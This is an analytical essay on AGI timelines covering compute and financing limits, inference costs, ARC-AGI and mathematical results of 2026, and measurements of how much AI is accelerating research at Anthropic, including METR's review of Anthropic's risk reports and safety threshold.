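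OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and growth continues at 2.5x a year, OpenAI alone would need about 188 gigawatts by the end of 2030. McKinsey projects demand of 156 gigawatts for all data centres that year, according to The Information. Sites with a large grid connection and permits are scarce and take years to prepare. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

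Data is another limit. Developers can make up for the shortage of internet text with reinforcement learning, but this needs even more chips, because most attempts at a hard problem fail and each one may teach the model very little. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that reinforcement learning scales "surprisingly poorly" and that this lengthens timelines. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he based this estimate on a few points from OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since.

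### Who pays for the growth

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for new data centres with cash from their other businesses. According to Epoch AI's trend lines, spending by the five largest overtook their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. They then have to cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on reserves. The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has raised $85 billion by selling shares. All five companies remain profitable, partly because their accounts spread the cost of a data centre over its working life.

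Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Of that debt, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the $34.5 billion if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

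Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That is convincing for deals worth tens of billions of dollars, but The Information puts the cost of McKinsey's 156 gigawatts at close to $7 trillion and regards capital as the main bottleneck. Suppliers' guarantees also offer less protection than they seem to, because a slump in demand for AI would hurt suppliers and borrowers at the same time.

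The loans depend on revenue continuing to rise. Anthropic's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If revenue stayed flat, OpenAI could not triple that spending again without a great deal of outside money.

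Two months is a short time, and if customers simply moved to Anthropic, the industry lost nothing. But the industry needs to grow a lot. Wiblin estimates that the data centres under construction in 2026 must eventually bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. In July he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for a combined $200 billion by December. With OpenAI at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to reach $150 billion to meet that total.

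### Are the models becoming too expensive to run?

If recent gains came mainly from having models generate more reasoning before they answer, further gains would need more and more inference compute, and using AI would eventually cost as much as employing the people it was meant to replace.

Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the model he assumed Anthropic had built it from. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reasoning model scored 6 percentage points higher when it used the same number of tokens. Letting it write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On two other tests, writing more accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. These results are good evidence about the step from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, but they don't show where the gains between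 later reasoning models came from, which Ord considered the more important question.

Two months later, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to work out what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At their most economical, they cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. At the limit of its ability, OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks it failed half the time. Models that could do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that could be several times too high.

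Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reanalysed METR's records of individual attempts, looking at tasks of the length that each model completes about half the time. Successful attempts cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share did not rise from one model to the next. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours, for example, cost a median of $1.29. Ord's method put the budget needed to reach that range at more than $10 per task, because a model reaches it on the chart only if the budget also covers its successes on much longer tasks.

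Ord's figures are closer to the cost of pushing a model to its limit, while Woodruff's are closer to the cost of an ordinary success. Woodruff's 3% is probably too low for a typical task, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper ones. But the trend matters more than the level for AGI dates, and Woodruff has better data on the trend. Even when he capped spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, the length of task that AI could complete doubled about every three months.

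The total cost of running AI models has risen mostly because they now do larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a task twice as long costs about twice as much whether a person or an AI does it. A gain in ability is unsustainable only if it comes from spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. The cost of any given ability also falls by very roughly 5–10x a year, according to Epoch AI, so a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

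In January 2026, Wiblin argued that AI was becoming uneconomic. By July he had largely withdrawn the argument and no longer expected inference costs to hold back capabilities much in the next few years. He notes that if a model costs 3% as much as a person, a company could give it 30 times as long to think and still pay no more than for the person, though the jump in performance would happen only once. Even when each task is cheap, millions of agents running at once can use up many chips, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute for agents is likely soon.

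### Could better algorithms make up for slower growth in compute?

Algorithmic progress may continue when growth in compute slows. If algorithms improve by the estimated factor of 6 a year and training compute grows by a factor of 4, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase takes 2.2 years. If growth in training compute drops to a factor of 1.5 and algorithms improve at the same pace, the same increase takes 3.1 years. On these assumptions, the chance of AGI in any one year falls by less than a third after 2030, which removes most of the case for a long wait.

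However, algorithmic progress needs compute for experiments, so it may slow too. If it fell to twofold a year, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years. The yearly chance of AGI would then fall by almost two-thirds. Researchers cannot tell from past data which of these cases is closer to the truth, because compute grew quickly throughout the period for which they have measured algorithmic progress.

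## Are there abilities that current methods cannot learn?

More compute brings AGI closer only if current methods can turn it into every ability that skilled cognitive work requires. Critics have argued for years that they can't. The abilities they most often name are learning from few examples, learning on the job, generalising far from the training data, building an internal model of how the world works, and original insight. If scaling never produces one of these and nothing else can substitute for it, AGI will require a new idea, and nobody can predict when that will come by extrapolating a trend.

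### What the AAAI survey found

People who expect a long wait for AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). According to the March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, with 67% from academia and 53% from North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

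The 76% is probably not a share of all 475 participants, because they chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% represents about 110 to 130 people who had chosen the topic.

It is also easy to read too much into the question's wording, which covered all current approaches, not just language models, but only scaling them up. A researcher who expected AGI in 2032 from today's methods plus one new idea could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The result is therefore decent evidence that academics doubted pure scaling in early 2025, before useful coding agents and the mathematics results of 2026, but it does not imply a date for AGI.

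### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not in how many it already has. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by his organisation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. 80,000 Hours (2025) counted him among the researchers who thought the current approach was fatally flawed and needed new ideas.

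*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) supports its claim with the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that played the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a professional player has practised for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which comes to about 23 years of play. On that assumption, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a person.

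The comparison is less informative about today's models. AlphaStar trained only on StarCraft, whereas a person comes to the game with years of other experience. Language models get general experience from pretraining, which still takes far more data than a person needs. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while a person probably hears and reads well under a billion words while growing up. After pretraining, however, a model may need very few examples to learn a new task, an ability that the ARC-AGI tests measure.

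Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two untrained members of the public solved every puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released on 25 March, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. The latest results in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

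| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best contest entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All frontier models | Below 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with only its own notes | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 72.56% |
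| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 100% |

Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an openly available language model write small programs to transform the grids and test these programs on the examples, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it reached only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The two systems differ in many ways, but the gap suggests that learning a new puzzle efficiently depends heavily on earlier, inefficient learning.

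ARC-AGI-3 also measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and counted their actions. With OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

The standard is not especially high. ARC Prize originally compared AI with the second-best human on each level, but *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unlucky early choice could then dominate a player's score. ARC Prize now uses the median, which is easier to beat. The move count also does not include how much a model thinks between moves. Even so, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported in the spring that Chollet would consider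 any rapid rise in scores real progress towards AGI, and the rise came in less than six months.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and fixed goals. Nearly three months after Astra's result, Patel still named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as a key difference between people and AI, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Both assessments could be right, since a commercial video game is far longer and more varied than one of Chollet's puzzles.

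### Learning on the job

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. While working, the model can use the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount at once, but it loses anything that drops out. With continual learning, the model itself would change with experience, as a person does.

Patel made this his main argument for longer timelines in 2025. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play, however good the notes became. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel that year that language models learn to imitate what people say but do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton therefore considered them a dead end.

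Written notes have worked better than the saxophone example suggests. ARC Prize tested Astra with two memory set-ups. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Better memory made a much bigger difference than extra reasoning. It raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning effort turned off.

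OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported the same for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. In Frieder's contest system, each agent uses ordinary files to record the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, then reads them later. Playing the test games doesn't change the model's parameters.

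These games take hours, but people learn a job over years. Suppose an agent produces a million tokens of work a day and has a context window of a million tokens. After a working year of 250 days, it has to either compress its experience 250-fold or search through it, and it can only find lessons it wrote down. Much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into notes. ARC-AGI-3 is the nearest thing to a standard test of learning on the job, but it covers a tiny part of the range from hours to years.

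Patel still thinks the gap is real. In November 2026 he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor, and that AI remained worse than people at almost everything. This is one employer's experience, but it is relevant because new video editors improve by learning a client's preferences.

### Generalising far from the training data

A model can answer a new question either because the question resembles something in its training data or because the model has learned a principle that applies more widely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are good at the first and unreliable at the second. He thinks they need to be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

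Bouchard adds that a model that can do more things because it trained on more things has not become better at generalising. Generalisation matters because training data covers some skills poorly. There are almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions, mainly for privacy reasons, and few records of high-stakes negotiations. A tool used in one kind of factory may appear in no videos. If models handle only what their data covers, developers would have to collect data for every such skill, and again whenever the work changed.

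Outsiders find this hard to test because they rarely know what a model has trained on. The hidden ARC-AGI puzzles use new rules, so a model can't simply memorise the answers, but their format is public. Developers can make thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. A high score therefore shows that a model can handle new problems of a familiar kind, but is weaker evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar occupation. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, which developers had not targeted. This fits the view that models improve most on the kinds of tasks companies train them to do.

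Marcus's critique also needs some updating, because many of today's agents write programs, run them and read the results, which lets a neural network use explicit symbols and rules. One could see this as vindicating Marcus or as proof that his objection no longer matters. The choice between these readings makes little difference to a timeline forecast, because scaling produced models that program well enough to supply much of the missing part themselves. Wiblin still lists generalisation far from the training data among the abilities that may be crucial and hard to train, along with the related question of how much training on checkable tasks helps with messy ones.

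### Models of the world

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long held that a system cannot learn an adequate world model by predicting text. He thinks AI must learn how the physical world behaves before it can plan reliably, and he wants to train it on video by having it predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel.

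The AAAI report similarly argues in one chapter that an agent that only reads text or watches video typically learns which things go together, whereas one that acts can test and revise its ideas about what causes what. But the chapter calls a body sufficient for learning causes, "not strictly necessary", so it doesn't support the claim that AGI must have one. It also mentions no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents that match people.

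ARC-AGI-3 tests world models on a small scale, since players have to predict the effects of their actions in order to plan. Astra wrote notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and the required order of moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for navigation, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. The human players had no such tools. These results make it hard to maintain that a language model cannot build a working model of an unfamiliar environment.

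The environments were small grids in which the same action always has the same effect. Kitchens and construction sites are far less predictable, and Bouchard argues that models cannot yet learn from video nearly as well as they learn from text. He considers this an unsolved research problem that more compute won't fix. How much it matters for an AGI date depends on the definition of AGI. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so a poor grasp of physics would delay AGI only if LeCun is right that reliable planning of any kind depends on physical understanding. The Metaculus question includes robotics, so a delay is more likely there.

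### Original insight and the mathematics of 2026

In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had generated trillions of tokens without producing one correct and novel idea in any academic field. Critics often explain this by saying that models only recombine what people have already written. Three mathematical results from 2026 test this explanation.

In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about unit distances. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians widely believed that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. According to Wiblin, the model was not specialised in mathematics and used no mathematical software. It listed the possible ways to disprove the conjecture, worked through them one at a time and kept working on the last one left.

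Wiblin was impressed but did not shorten his timelines. Few mathematicians had tried to refute the conjecture, because most thought it was true. The proof borrowed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics, which suits a model trained on text from many fields, and it was so laborious that one person who had started on the same approach gave up. OpenAI had not said how much compute it had spent on other problems without success. Wiblin wanted to see a model suddenly reconceive a whole problem, which as far as he knew had never happened.

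He recorded those doubts on 3 July. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which underlies much of the theory of which problems are hard for computers. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver tries to set n yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list of simple conditions holds. Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. The faster methods known before October still took about c^n steps for some number c above 1, and the hypothesis was that every method must. The new algorithm takes fewer than c^n steps for any c above 1, however close to 1, once n is large enough.

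OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. A lucky accident is unlikely, because two companies' models reached the result so close together. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The simpler proofs suggest that experts had been missing an idea, and that the models did more than carry out a calculation too long for people.

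A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, and many of the best had spent years trying to prove it, so it had not stayed unproved for lack of effort.

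Bouchard's claim that language models never produce a correct new idea therefore no longer holds. The weaker claim that they only recombine known ideas is hard to test because, as Wiblin himself points out, most human mathematics also applies known tools to new problems. Anyone who dismisses a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as recombination would have to explain why the same standard doesn't rule out most mathematicians' work.

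We don't yet know whether this originality extends to problems without a checkable answer. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 5,000 attempts and a program that recognises a valid proof, its chance of success is over 99%. If the same model proposes 5,000 business strategies and five are excellent, somebody still has to find those five, and may need years to learn whether they chose well.

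People had also posed all three problems. Part of Riemann's achievement was seeing that the zeros of an obscure function determine how the primes are distributed, and no program can check whether a new question will prove as fruitful. Patel suggests a harder test of insight, in which a model is trained only on texts written before 1700 to see how quickly it works out general relativity. The model could not have learned the theory, or the concepts that led to it, from its training data.

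### When is a workaround good enough?

The best general reply to the sceptics is Wiblin's point that the coding agents of late 2025 succeeded even though the supposed blockers remained. A sceptic can answer that developers worked around the gaps without closing them, and that such workarounds may succeed only on some kinds of task.

Programming offers unusually good substitutes for the missing abilities. The code and the record of past changes preserve the work of earlier sessions, so an agent that has forgotten everything can recover the context by reading them. Tests quickly show whether a change works, and the internet is full of code to train on. Patel's video editor would have far fewer such substitutes, because much of what the client wants isn't written down anywhere and no program can test whether a cut is funny.

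The definition of AGI matters here too. A system that needs thousands of times more data than a person fails Chollet's definition, however well it performs. LEAP's definition concerns only results and cost, so a model with a clumsy memory could still qualify. Most AGI forecasts use a definition like LEAP's, under which a reliable workaround at a reasonable cost is as good as a solution.

A long list of gaps can also make failure look more likely than it is. If each of the five abilities had an independent 20% chance of blocking AGI, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. But the gaps overlap. Better memory, for example, helped Astra both to learn from little experience and to keep track of a game's rules. If the overlap were complete, so that either all five blocked AGI or none did, the chance would be only 20%. With partial overlap, it would be between 20% and 67%.

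Even a gap with no workaround delays AGI only until somebody closes it, and AI may help find the solution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more sceptical view, that current architectures may also be unable to invent the ones that would work. The new 3-SAT algorithm counts against this view because it was a technical idea that specialists had thought impossible. However, a computer can check a proof cheaply, while a new training method may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

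## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI developers already use AI for much of their own research, including the search for better training methods. Published figures for the speedup range from under 2x to more than 45x, mainly because they measure four different quantities.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | How much code AI produces, or its share of the total | Over 90% of new code in September 2026 |
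| Coding uplift | How many times faster programming gets done | About 1.6 in April 2026 |
| Research uplift | How many times faster researchers get through all their work, including coding | Up to 12 in staff polls in October 2026 |
| Speed of capability progress | How fast models improve compared with an earlier period | About 1.9 in the year to October 2026 |

Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it four times as fast. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 70, with 10 spent on coding and 60 on everything else, so research is only about 1.43 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, research would be about 1.67 times as fast. Even then, the team would have to do its other work 1.2 times as fast to double its original research speed.

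Capability progress speeds up even less. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and models also improve because developers train them with more compute, which researchers don't add by working faster.

### Code written and work led by AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code merged per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain.

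Output per engineer at Anthropic in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing by the company. If this count is comparable to the earlier one, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in three months. Research is unlikely to have sped up nearly as much.

The team in the example kept the same mix of work, so its code output could rise at most 1.67-fold. An eightfold rise therefore means that Anthropic's staff have changed the mix and now produce a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The value of that code depends on how far it can substitute for other work. In one common economic model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. With a 40% share and no change in the other work, eight times the code yields 8^0.4, or about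 2.3, times the research.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, found that each of the several standard assumptions he tried implied a research uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. This holds only if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. For 45 times the code, the formula above gives an uplift of 4.6, twice the figure for the previous quarter. It is more likely that many of the extra lines are worth little than that the uplift doubled in one quarter.

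The quality of AI-written code is a concern. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code that had passed automatic tests. Agents had probably improved by then, since in a small set of real tasks in METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code often passed the tests but "very rarely passed manual review".

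Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This share is a closer measure of research uplift than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and Claude could lead work without doing it faster than a person would. Anthropic still considers Claude weak at choosing which goals to pursue.

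Even when an agent does a whole task alone, the time it saves depends on how often it succeeds. Suppose a researcher hands over a three-hour task, spends half an hour explaining it and checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent fails. At a success rate of 25%, the task takes an average of 2.75 hours of the researcher's time, only 15 minutes less than doing it by hand. At 50% it takes 2 hours, a speed-up of 1.5, and at 80% it takes 1.1 hours.

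### What happens in controlled trials

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up coding is to randomly choose the tasks on which developers can use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who listed tasks they already needed to do on open-source projects they knew well. According to a follow-up by METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

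The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who already knew their code thoroughly. In a later trial, by contrast, developers who had taken part in the first one finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the later trial understates the benefit. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part. Its records of working time were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

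A trial can miss a large effect if developers keep some tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. AI would then save 5 hours out of 20. If the developer keeps the five tasks that AI would speed up out of the trial, to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will show no benefit. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much.

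### Why people overestimate their own speed-up

Before METR's first trial, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. Afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%, but it had slowed them down. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, one participant accepts the measurement but questions how widely it applies. The participant was surprised by the result and now has less confidence in the feeling of working faster.

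AI's effect on research speed is hard to measure, partly because nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, and partly because people change which tasks they do when they have it. In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools and asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning how much more useful the work is to the person, their team or its leaders. Suppose a researcher spends an hour with AI making charts that would have taken eight hours by hand. The speed-up on that task is eightfold, but if the researcher would otherwise have skipped the charts, the gain in value may be close to nothing. Speed can also understate the benefit when AI helps people take on more valuable work.

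Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large productivity gains from AI. In an earlier survey of its heaviest AI users, which commenters discuss in *wunan's Shortform*, the median answer was a twofold uplift and the mean was over threefold, so a few people must have given very large figures. After Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported being four times as productive. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October 2026, some estimates were as high as twelvefold.

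These answers would be more useful if outsiders knew what Anthropic had asked. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research criticizes the company for not publishing the question or saying how long people spent answering it. An engineer who writes code four times as fast could easily answer "four" to a question about overall productivity, even though their research uplift would be 1.43 using the figures above.

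METR found similar problems when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence that the model could not do the work.

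### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for the unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

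For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to track capability progress, the last of the four quantities. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Some of Anthropic's acceleration may also simply be catching up, since its baseline would be unusually slow if nostalgebraist is right that it sped up later than OpenAI.

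From all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is uncertain partly because Anthropic's best models now get close to full marks on many benchmarks. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were also becoming harder to measure.

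Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key measurements from intermediate stages of the work and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which was hard to reach even with full access because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

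There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had checked that person's work. On the other hand, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of fast progress may appeal to investors. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

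### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. At 80%, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure about the 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

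An acceleration of this size is not enough to show that AI caused it. The whole field sped up by about as much in 2024, when AI did little research, and Epoch AI linked that change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR thinks factors other than AI helped start Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic credited the jump in capability at Mythos Preview to human research.

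Hiring may also have contributed. dprkay counted two researchers who mentioned it among the eleven METR quoted, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". So if AI has caused most of the acceleration, it has done so largely by helping people work faster. There is good public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but outsiders have little besides METR's word to support the claim that AI is the main cause.

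### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under twofold. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speedup.

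In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

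Anthropic's later public estimates were also below METR's 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. Globaia notes that METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anyone who follows only the public models will therefore tend to notice an acceleration late.

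### How much faster must the researchers be working?

If AI has nearly doubled the speed of capability progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by a good deal more. Cotra infers the researchers' speedup from the speedup in progress in two steps.

Effective compute depends on training compute and algorithms, and faster researchers directly improve only the algorithms. By the earlier estimates for the whole field, training compute grows 4.3-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these contribute 0.63 and 0.78 a year, a total of 1.41. If training compute grows no faster, doubling that total requires algorithms to progress 2.8 times as fast, contributing 2.19 instead of 0.78.

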